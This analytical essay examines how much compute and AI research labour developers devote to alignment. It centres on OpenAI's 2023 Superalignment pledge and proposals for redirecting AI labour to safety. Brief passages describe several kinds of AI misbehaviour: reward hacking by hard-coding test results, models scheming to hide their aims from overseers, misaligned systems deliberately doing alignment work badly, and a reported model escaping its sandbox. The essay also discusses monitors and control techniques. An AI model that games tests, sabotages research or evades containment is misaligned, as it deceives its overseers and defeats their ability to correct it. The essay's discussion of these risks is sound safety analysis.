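# How much AI labour and compute goes to alignment when AI speeds up AI research

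## What the alignment share measures

The alignment share of an AI developer is the fraction of its computing power, or of the research its AI systems carry out, that goes to making those systems safe. It becomes important when AI systems do most of the research behind the next generation. The developer must then decide how to divide this AI labour between making AI more capable and making sure it does what the developer wants.

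The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity "to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". It defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Alignment research therefore aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do. For example, a researcher might train a model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, or study the numbers inside a model to find out what it is computing, which is called interpretability. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, for instance through a new training method or a way to run a model on fewer chips.

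Both kinds of research need compute, the computing power of AI chips in data centres. Developers use compute to train models, which means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. They also use it to run finished models (inference) and to do experiments, such as trying an idea on a small model before committing to a large training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, generating text to train other models, and other research. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23 and 12 percent on final runs, respectively.

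### Labour that runs on chips

As long as people do the research, a company allocates labour and compute as two separate scarce resources. It pays researchers salaries and gives them compute for their experiments. AI labour is research work done by AI systems, and it also comes out of the compute budget, because each additional researcher is another running copy of a model, which needs chips.

AI labour for alignment research is already cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test ways to correct faults such as flattery and deception in other models. An hour of one AI researcher's work cost about $4 in inference, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 excludes the cost of experiments, and each method that an AI researcher tried also needed about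 half an hour of training on a chip. In an earlier, similar project, Anthropic put the combined cost of compute and model use at about $22 an hour.

The supply of AI labour can also grow faster than any organisation could hire people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that each advance speeds up the next.

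A chip that runs an AI researcher on alignment could instead run one on capabilities, run an experiment, or serve a paying customer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats the division of compute as a three-way competition of this kind, in which funding safety also changes the service customers get.

In the fourth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems drive further progress in capabilities. In the other, people use safe AI systems to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable systems to improve it further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. If alignment research has to wait for human labour while capabilities research does not, he expects people to lose control of AI fairly quickly, at least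 where alignment is hard and nobody holds capabilities back.

Some people think AI labour will be useless or unsafe for alignment until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves, so a bigger share of that labour would achieve very little before then. Carlsmith attributes a strong version of this view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and thinks it would be foolish to give up on using AI labour for alignment before seriously trying it. If he is right, alignment needs a good deal of the AI labour, but his argument does not establish how much. It also remains open whether the division of AI labour determines if alignment keeps up when AI speeds up both kinds of research.

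### One amount, several percentages

The alignment share depends on the total it is measured against. Researchers often count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Consider a hypothetical developer with one million units. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Suppose the developer uses half its compute for research and training and half for serving customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025. Suppose also that 50,000 units from the research half run AI researchers, and that 10,000 units go to alignment.

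| Denominator | Size in H100-equivalents | Alignment share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Compute for research and training | 500,000 | 2% |
| Compute for running AI researchers | 50,000 | 20% |

A company could truthfully announce any of these figures, but the last one needs the extra assumption that all 10,000 units run AI researchers, which would leave no chips for experiments. If 2,000 units ran the researchers and 8,000 ran their experiments, alignment would have 4 percent of the AI labour but still 1 percent of all compute.

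The split between labour and experiments probably matters a good deal. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects a leading developer to spend only about 6 percent of its compute on running AI researchers in 2027, because running more would leave too little for experiments. He expects the share for experiments to rise from 4 percent in 2024 to 35 percent by the end of 2027, and calls these figures a best guess. If a developer gave alignment a fifth of its AI researchers but almost none of its experiment compute, alignment would have a large share of the labour, but many of those researchers would be idle for lack of compute to run experiments.

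Dean's forecast accompanies the scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario's 3 percent for alignment uses yet another denominator, a group of internal workloads that excludes training runs as well as customer use.

The alignment share also depends on when total compute is measured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the invented developer grew at that pace and kept alignment at 10,000 units, alignment would fall from 1 percent of all compute to a quarter of a percent within a year. A pledge therefore has to specify whether it covers the compute a company has now or the compute it will have later. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent covered the compute the company had secured by then.

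The share measured in spending differs slightly from the share measured in computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave hardware idle more often than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar of research compute may buy less computation.

Companies rarely disclose any of these quantities, so outsiders have had to use proxies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used a rough estimate of staffing and likened the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the companies' research output, though its author concedes that the link between this proxy and the quantity of interest is dubious. Headcount will probably become a worse guide as AI takes over the research, since ten people might direct a handful of AI researchers or many thousands.

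### What counts as alignment research

The amount of labour and compute that goes to alignment is harder to measure than the total, because much of the work that makes AI systems safer also makes them easier to sell.

Training a model to follow instructions is the standard example of work that is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) use it in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to illustrate their remark that there is no clear boundary between the two kinds of research.

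Reward hacking is similar. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them. Alignment researchers worry about this because a system that games its tests today may game more important ones later, and customers dislike it because the program doesn't work.

Monitoring is also hard to classify. A company that has one AI model check the outputs of another is protecting itself against misbehaviour, but only designing and testing the monitor is research, while running it is part of operations. Dean keeps monitoring separate from alignment in his forecast. His rule of thumb assumes that a monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the models it watches for the same amount of text, and reads half of what passes through them, so monitoring takes a twentieth as much compute as running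 those models. At the invented developer, with 500,000 units serving customers and 50,000 running AI researchers, monitoring would take 27,500 units, nearly three times the whole alignment budget. If the company counted monitoring as alignment, alignment's share of all compute would rise from 1 percent to almost 4. Suppose instead that 6,000 of the original 10,000 alignment units went to instruction-following and reward hacking, work that the product teams wanted anyway. A strict count would exclude those units, and the share would fall to 0.4 percent.

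*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that it is possible to detect and count chips, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But an outside inspector would struggle to tell alignment research from capabilities research, because the chips may be doing much the same thing in both cases. Even sincere alignment research can end up advancing capabilities.

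For setting a budget, it is more useful to separate the work a company would do for commercial reasons from the work that needs its own funding. In *ceselder's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that alignment is already commercially useful, since nobody wants to buy a product that leaks personal data or fakes its test results. A reply partly agreed, but made exceptions for interpretability and for preventing scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. The risk that a model will scheme in two years does not reduce a company's sales today.

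Delaney and colleagues give some idea of where the line ran in 2024. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022, and asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product gave companies a reason to do each kind of work. Better use of human feedback, which has obvious product value, accounted for 39 percent of the papers. For three areas they found few papers or none, and did not expect the incentives to improve much:

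- building small models that misbehave on purpose, to see whether safety techniques work on them (one paper);
- risks from AI systems interacting with one another (none);
- designing systems to be safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs (two).

Product value can't be the only explanation, because interpretability came second with 24 percent. The count covers only research that companies chose to publish, and Delaney and colleagues note that a company may withhold safety research that would help competitors build better models.

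The boundary between alignment work and ordinary product work also shifts. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post, says companies had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked a company. Its main argument is that donors who pay for work companies would soon do anyway mostly save those companies money. By the same reasoning, a company that uses its safety budget for fixes its product teams had already planned raises its reported alignment share without increasing the amount of alignment research.

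Alignment work done for commercial reasons is still useful, since a model that no longer cheats on its tests is better whoever paid for the fix. The risk is that such work stops too early, because a product team has little reason to continue once customers no longer notice a fault. The post's author worries about companies that hide problems instead of fixing them, in ways that produce deceptive systems.

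### Share, amount and quality

Even with an agreed numerator and denominator, the alignment share is only one of three things that could change the result, along with the absolute amount of alignment research and its quality.

Alignment's share of resources and the amount it receives can move in opposite directions. If the invented developer's compute quadruples while alignment's share of it falls from 1 percent to half a percent, alignment research gets 20,000 units instead of 10,000. More efficient inference widens the gap between share and amount, since each unit also runs more AI researchers. If a company's AI labour grew 25-fold in a year, the rate given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the company could cut alignment's share of that labour to a fifth of its previous level and still have five times as much alignment labour.

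Capabilities research would also have grown, and by more. If alignment gets a fraction *s* of the AI research labour and capabilities research gets the rest, the ratio of alignment to capabilities labour is *s*/(1 − *s*), however many chips the company buys. At 5 percent, there is one AI researcher on alignment for every nineteen on capabilities, and at 20 percent there is one for every four.

Whether the amount or the ratio matters more depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If it takes a roughly fixed body of work, a small share of a very large workforce might finish it. If each more capable model brings new ways to go wrong, alignment has to keep pace with capabilities, and the ratio matters a great deal. In both cases, progress also depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in effort brings, and doubling the labour seldom doubles the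 results.

Counting chips doesn't measure the quality of alignment research, meaning how much each unit of it helps make the systems in use safe. In an Anthropic project that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, nine copies of Claude worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that is lost when the teacher is weak, while two human researchers had recovered 23 percent. But the experiments ran on small models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. An alignment share would still count each chip-hour of that project the same as one spent on a method that worked in production.

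## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent and what became of it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem the team would work on. People often shorten this to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, which would be a much larger promise because OpenAI has far more compute now than it had in July 2023.

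The problem was how to make a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans, do what people intend. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical challenges within four years, by mid-2027, and admitted that it might fail. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike seemed happy with the resources. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

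### The automated alignment researcher

In 2023 developers aligned their models largely with human feedback, which OpenAI expected to fail for systems much smarter than the people giving the feedback. It therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale on aligning superintelligence. The plan is an example of Carlsmith's safety feedback loop.

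OpenAI described how the team would try to make the first automated researcher trustworthy. The team would train it with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate work that people find hard to judge. It would also study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they can't. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would then test the procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected the worst of them.

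This plan needs more compute over time. The early experiments can use fairly small models, and the need is greatest once the automated researcher works and OpenAI wants to run many copies of it. A company following the plan might reasonably use little compute in the first year and a lot in the fourth.

### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. On 14 May, Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever was leaving. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI told the about 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

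A week after the news about Sutskever, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), based on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI divided its compute among its teams every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request what the company called flex compute. According to the sources, OpenAI never set aside the promised amount, gave the Superalignment team a much smaller allocation from the quarterly budget, and routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among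 those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

A research department would have reason to resist the pledge, because it covered a fifth of all secured compute, including the chips that served customers, but the team's share had to come out of the research budget. Research had about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, a larger part in 2024. If research had two thirds of the compute in 2023, a fifth of the total would have been 30 percent of the research budget. With an even split, it would have been 40 percent. OpenAI would have had to take that compute from projects that were already competing for it.

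Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, although he formally remained at the company until the following May. The sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its compute.

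One source disagreed about the timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. The timing affects what other companies can learn from the case. If the shortage began in November, it came mainly from the loss of one powerful advocate after a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, an unusual event. A shortage dating from July would mean that OpenAI had announced the pledge without changing how it allocated chips. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the sources all agreed that the team had never been near 20 percent, and a shortage can exist from the start and still get worse. In either case, a four-year promise is fragile if it depends on one executive's standing at each quarterly meeting.

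Kahn's sources were anonymous, and several may have had grievances. They also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity for criticising the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change the paperwork. Leike confirmed part of the sources' account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in recent months.

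In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, an early version of the problem that nine copies of Claude later worked on at Anthropic. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

A more specific number appeared two years later, in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, they found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, and on the oldest hardware. Older chips do less computation each, so if the percentage is a share of chips, the team's share of the computing power was even smaller.

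Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that would be 20,000, or 800 for each of the 25 or so people on the team. At 1 to 2 percent, the team would have had 1,000 to 2,000, or 40 to 80 each. That is enough for many experiments on small models, but at most a tenth of what the announcement had led people to expect.

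There is good evidence that the team got far less than 20 percent, because Kahn's sources, Leike and the New Yorker's investigation all support that conclusion. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge is harder to say, because that depends on what the pledge required and by when.

### A fifth of a fixed base

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

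Suppose that OpenAI used one unit of compute in the first year of the pledge and that its compute then tripled every year. Over four years it would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. The pledge covers only compute secured by July 2023, so suppose also that the base for the 20 percent stays at one unit. The table shows alignment's share of OpenAI's compute in each year if OpenAI spends 20 percent of that base on alignment every year, or if it spreads the 20 percent over the four years.

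| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's compute, in units | Share if alignment gets 20% of the base each year | Share if alignment gets 5% of the base each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 40 | 2% | 0.5% |

Alignment gets 0.8 units at 20 percent of the base each year and 0.2 units at 5 percent. A promise of 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI used would have given it 8 units, ten times the first amount and forty times the second.

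OpenAI's electric power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer, Friar (2026). Its computing power grew somewhat faster because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then to 1.7 million. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data, partly because they rest on assumptions about which chips OpenAI used.

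If compute grows fourfold each year, the four years total 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 units. Twenty percent of the base each year is then about 0.9 percent of the total, and 5 percent of the base each year is about 0.2 percent. In H100-equivalents, a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was 5 percent of its compute a year later and a little over 1 percent of its compute at the end of 2025.

Growth may not stay that fast for the whole period. OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. But Epoch AI still considers another fourfold rise in computing power plausible for 2026. It cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as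 much as in 2025. Slower growth in the final year would raise the shares in the example somewhat, but they would remain far below 20 percent.

The schedule matters even when the total stays the same. If OpenAI gave alignment 1 percent of the base in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 percent in the fourth, the final allocation would use only 0.6 percent of OpenAI's compute that year in the example where compute triples every year. AI chips have also historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so after three years the same amount of computation would cost less than half as much.

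A company that delays can therefore keep its promise while giving up very little. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is close to what the team should have received in its first year on this schedule. Waiting is partly justified, because an automated alignment researcher can't use much compute before it exists. But the team was asking for chips in the first year to run experiments, and compute that arrives in 2027 can't help people decide in 2024 which methods are worth pursuing.

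The fixed base also fits badly with the last stage of OpenAI's plan, which was to run automated researchers on vast amounts of compute. By then, the company's capabilities research would have far more compute than in 2023. Even if alignment got 20 percent of the base in the fourth year of the example, it would have less than a hundredth of the company's compute.

In effect, OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, stated as a percentage. More efficient inference would let that amount run more AI researchers each year, but capabilities research would gain from the same efficiency and also get new chips.

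OpenAI may have chosen a fixed base simply because a company can't set aside compute that it doesn't yet have and may never be able to afford. But it could have promised a fifth of whatever compute it later acquired, so that the amount pledged would have grown with the company.

### What "secured" may include

All of these figures are based on the assumption that OpenAI had secured only the chips it was using in the first year. "Secured" may also cover chips that a company has ordered or reserved but not yet received. Friar writes that securing compute takes "commitments made years in advance", so much of OpenAI's later compute may already have been under contract in July 2023.

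Suppose OpenAI had by then secured all the compute it would use in the second year, which is three units in the example with tripling. Alignment would get a fifth of one unit in the first year and a fifth of three units in each later year. That is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2 units, or 5 percent of the total. If OpenAI had also secured everything it would use in the third year, alignment would get 4.4 units, or 11 percent. The pledge would amount to 20 percent only if OpenAI had already secured all the compute it would use until 2027, which is hard to believe given how quickly it has signed new deals since.

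It is also unclear whose chips count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI estimates that including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent.

OpenAI did not publish the amount of compute the 20 percent was calculated from, so outsiders can't choose between these readings. The pledge could plausibly amount to anywhere from half a percent to perhaps 10 percent of the compute OpenAI uses over the four years.

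### Who was supposed to get the compute

On 22 July 2024, two months after the team ended, Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was upholding the commitment and had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a public post on 1 August, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV).

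If OpenAI is right, Kahn's sources described the budget of only one of several recipients, so a small budget for the Superalignment team doesn't by itself break the pledge. The 2023 announcement gives OpenAI some support. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing methods to putting them into use.

But in the announcement, OpenAI promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Safety across the company includes all of that work, so OpenAI's later account not only allows more teams to share the compute but also lets the company count work it had treated as separate. Kwon's reply also doesn't explain the refusals. If other teams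 were using the promised compute for superintelligence alignment, OpenAI could have named them and said roughly how much they used, but it did neither.

The wider definition makes the pledge much easier to meet. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models. The 20 percent is the extra compute needed to monitor other work and is unrelated to the pledge. If OpenAI had monitored just a tenth of the compute it had at the end of 2025 at that rate, the monitoring would have taken about 34,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 20,000 that made up a fifth of its compute at the end of 2023. OpenAI could then have met the whole pledge without funding any alignment research.

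OpenAI's priorities seem to have moved in this direction by the time it answered the senators. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company should keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes their approach as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about how to make later, more powerful ones safe. Such testing is useful and may teach researchers things that theory would not, but it is also work that a company needs for its next release anyway.

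OpenAI said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people building the models may have more influence on those models. But the move also made the pledge harder to track, because the team's compute had been a separate item in a quarterly budget, and now somebody would have to decide project by project what counted as alignment.

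Altman has since described OpenAI's safety work more vaguely. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of disasters that could end or permanently disempower humanity, an OpenAI representative seemed not to recognise this as a field of work. That response is poor evidence of how much OpenAI spends on safety research. OpenAI has also put more into safety at times without mentioning the pledge. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

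### Who could check

In 2023 OpenAI said that solving the alignment problem would include convincing machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved. The announcement set no such test for the compute pledge. It included no starting amount, yearly target or plan to report progress, and it didn't assign anyone outside the company to check.

The senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment and, if so, to describe its steps. They asked for the percentage it was spending on safety research only if the answer was no, which made it easy to avoid giving a number. OpenAI said yes and gave no percentage. The senators also described the commitment as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without the limit to compute secured by July 2023, so its yes could sound like a much larger commitment than the original one.

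Inside the company, the nonprofit's board was the natural body to check the pledge, since its job was to hold OpenAI to its mission. In spring 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders went to trial. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board until November 2023, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what the chief executive was telling it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If so, the board would have struggled to verify a figure for alignment compute that came from the same management.

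Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety in OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also testified before the jury. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the work her team and the Superalignment team had done. When OpenAI's side asked her about the massive amounts of compute that AI development requires, she answered that commercial products needed it but the mission did not necessarily. The Mendocino Voice reports no figure from her for the Superalignment team's compute. It also reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both teams, but May 2024 is the more reliable date for the Superalignment team because Kahn reported its end within days of it happening.

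The trial was poorly suited to settling whether OpenAI had delivered the promised compute. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about the dangers of AI. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports, but it was deciding Musk's claims about the charity.

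The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say that it is keeping the pledge. If it had delivered nothing so far and its compute quadrupled again in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents, it could fulfil the whole pledge on the narrowest reading by giving alignment 20,000 H100-equivalents for the final year. That would be about 0.3 percent of its compute. Even to verify that OpenAI had met this narrow reading, an outsider would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts towards the pledge, and how much compute each of them has used since then.

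## Promises since then: redirecting AI labour, or fixing a minimum

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but the team's idea that AI systems should do much of the safety research is now common. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, says it appears in the public safety plans of at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that as AI improves, the companies will "incorporate the AIs themselves into their safety plans more and more". Some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a distinct period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

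80,000 Hours writes in its summary of the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026) that none of the companies has committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour to safety when the time comes. OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge is at most a partial exception, since it covers only compute secured by July 2023 and expires in July 2027.

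### Cotra's case for redirecting AI labour

Cotra's argument starts at the point where AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at a leading company. Progress that people had expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. At first the AI systems would be very useful but not yet very dangerous. She thinks that, by default, there might be about 12 months between the automation of research and a superintelligence that people can't control. She wants society to use those months to redirect as much AI labour as it can from improving AI to protecting people from the next generation of AI.

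Everything else on her list depends on alignment research, because people can't rely on the other work unless the systems doing it are honest and steerable. She would also have AI systems find and patch software vulnerabilities before attackers use them, speed up the detection of new pathogens and the production of countermeasures, and help people negotiate and reason together. Because her list covers much more than alignment research, a company could redirect half of its AI labour in her sense and still devote only a small share of the total to alignment.

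On the default path Cotra describes, almost 100 percent of AI labour goes into making AI better and making more of it, and in a complete pause none does. A company or government could choose any share in between. She would much rather the transition took ten years than one, but she thinks redirecting the labour makes sense at either speed.

The plan depends on having enough time between AI becoming useful and becoming uncontrollable. If that gap lasted only days or weeks, people would probably not notice in time to redirect anything. The AI systems also need to be good at more than capabilities research. Cotra can imagine systems that are brilliant at making the next model learn from less data, for example, but poor at everything else. People would then have months of warning but no useful labour to redirect. She worries about this less for alignment than for philosophy or policy, because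 a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, and the safety researchers she knows already get large speedups from AI.

Another difficulty is that the AI systems doing the work may be misaligned. A system that wanted to take over would have a reason to do alignment research badly. Cotra points out that it would have the same reason to do biodefence badly, so keeping AI systems off alignment research would not avoid the problem. She is fairly optimistic about control techniques, which are ways to get useful work from a model without trusting it. But people will slow the research down if they check everything the AI systems do, and if they stop checking, they give the systems the power to take over.

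### Why companies might not do it

Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies redirect too little of their AI labour to safety, rather than that alignment is too hard or that misaligned systems sabotage the work. In her example, a company has AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people and puts the equivalent of 100 on safety. That might be more safety researchers than the company has ever employed, but it is only 0.1 percent of its AI labour.

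The main reason is competition, since a company that slows down alone risks being overtaken. Redirecting labour is therefore against its narrow interest, even if everyone would benefit from all companies doing it. The labour also has other attractive uses. A company can use it to make products that people want to buy, and Cotra doesn't rule out a company using a large lead to seize power for itself.

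She also doubts that a large corporation can change direction abruptly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that a company might spend a short window debating whether to change yet. Cotra would therefore like companies to steadily increase the share of their internal AI use that goes to safety as models improve, so that the final jump is small. She wants them to report the split between safety and capabilities separately for human labour, AI inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

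This is mostly an argument from incentives, but the Superalignment case supports it. OpenAI refused its team's requests for chips even though it had publicly promised a specific amount of compute and faced only ordinary commercial competition. The pressure would be far greater if a few months' lead could decide who builds superintelligence. On the other hand, OpenAI's managers in 2023 had no clear sign that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Cotra hopes that requiring companies to make such a sign public would help them coordinate. Wiblin suggested a contract under which each company uses half of its compute for safety, so that none loses its relative position. Cotra expects antitrust law to be an obstacle, though a government could make an exception or coordinate the companies itself.

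### Buying the labour from outside

If companies won't redirect enough AI labour to alignment, others could pay for it. In October 2025, when Cotra spoke, more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thinks that within a few years most of it might pay for access to AI models or rented chips, because AI systems may by then do better work than most of the people the foundation funds. She and Wiblin discuss keeping billions of dollars ready to spend very quickly once AI research speeds up.

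At $22 an hour, which is what one of Anthropic's automated alignment projects cost, a billion dollars would pay for about 45 million hours of research, roughly what 23,000 people work in a year. A billion is only 2 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026, but alignment budgets are small enough that it could matter. If OpenAI gave alignment 1 percent of that $50 billion, an extra billion would triple the alignment budget.

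However, the labour may not be for sale when it is most valuable. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best models to itself and sell weaker ones that are just good enough to beat the competition. It might also charge a very high price for access, because it can't use the chips it rents out to improve its own models. Cotra suggests that foundations hedge against high prices by owning shares in chip companies such as Nvidia, or by owning chips that they rent out in normal times and use for safety research later. A foundation that owned chips would still need a deal to run the latest models on them.

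She expects the market to be fairly open at first, with the leading companies about a month apart and under pressure to sell. She is much less sure what happens afterwards, because a small lead can grow into a large one if each company's progress keeps accelerating. Outside money would therefore be most useful early, but foundations aren't built to spend that fast. At Open Philanthropy a grant could pass through up to four layers of approval, and Wiblin can imagine donors hesitating because they fear spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Outside researchers would also be limited to the models companies chose to release, which may not be the ones that most need alignment research.

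### At least one third

A fixed minimum would leave a company less to decide under pressure. The best-known proposal is from Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they asked major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. Carrier Management (2023) reported the call in October, a week before an international summit on AI safety in England. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team.

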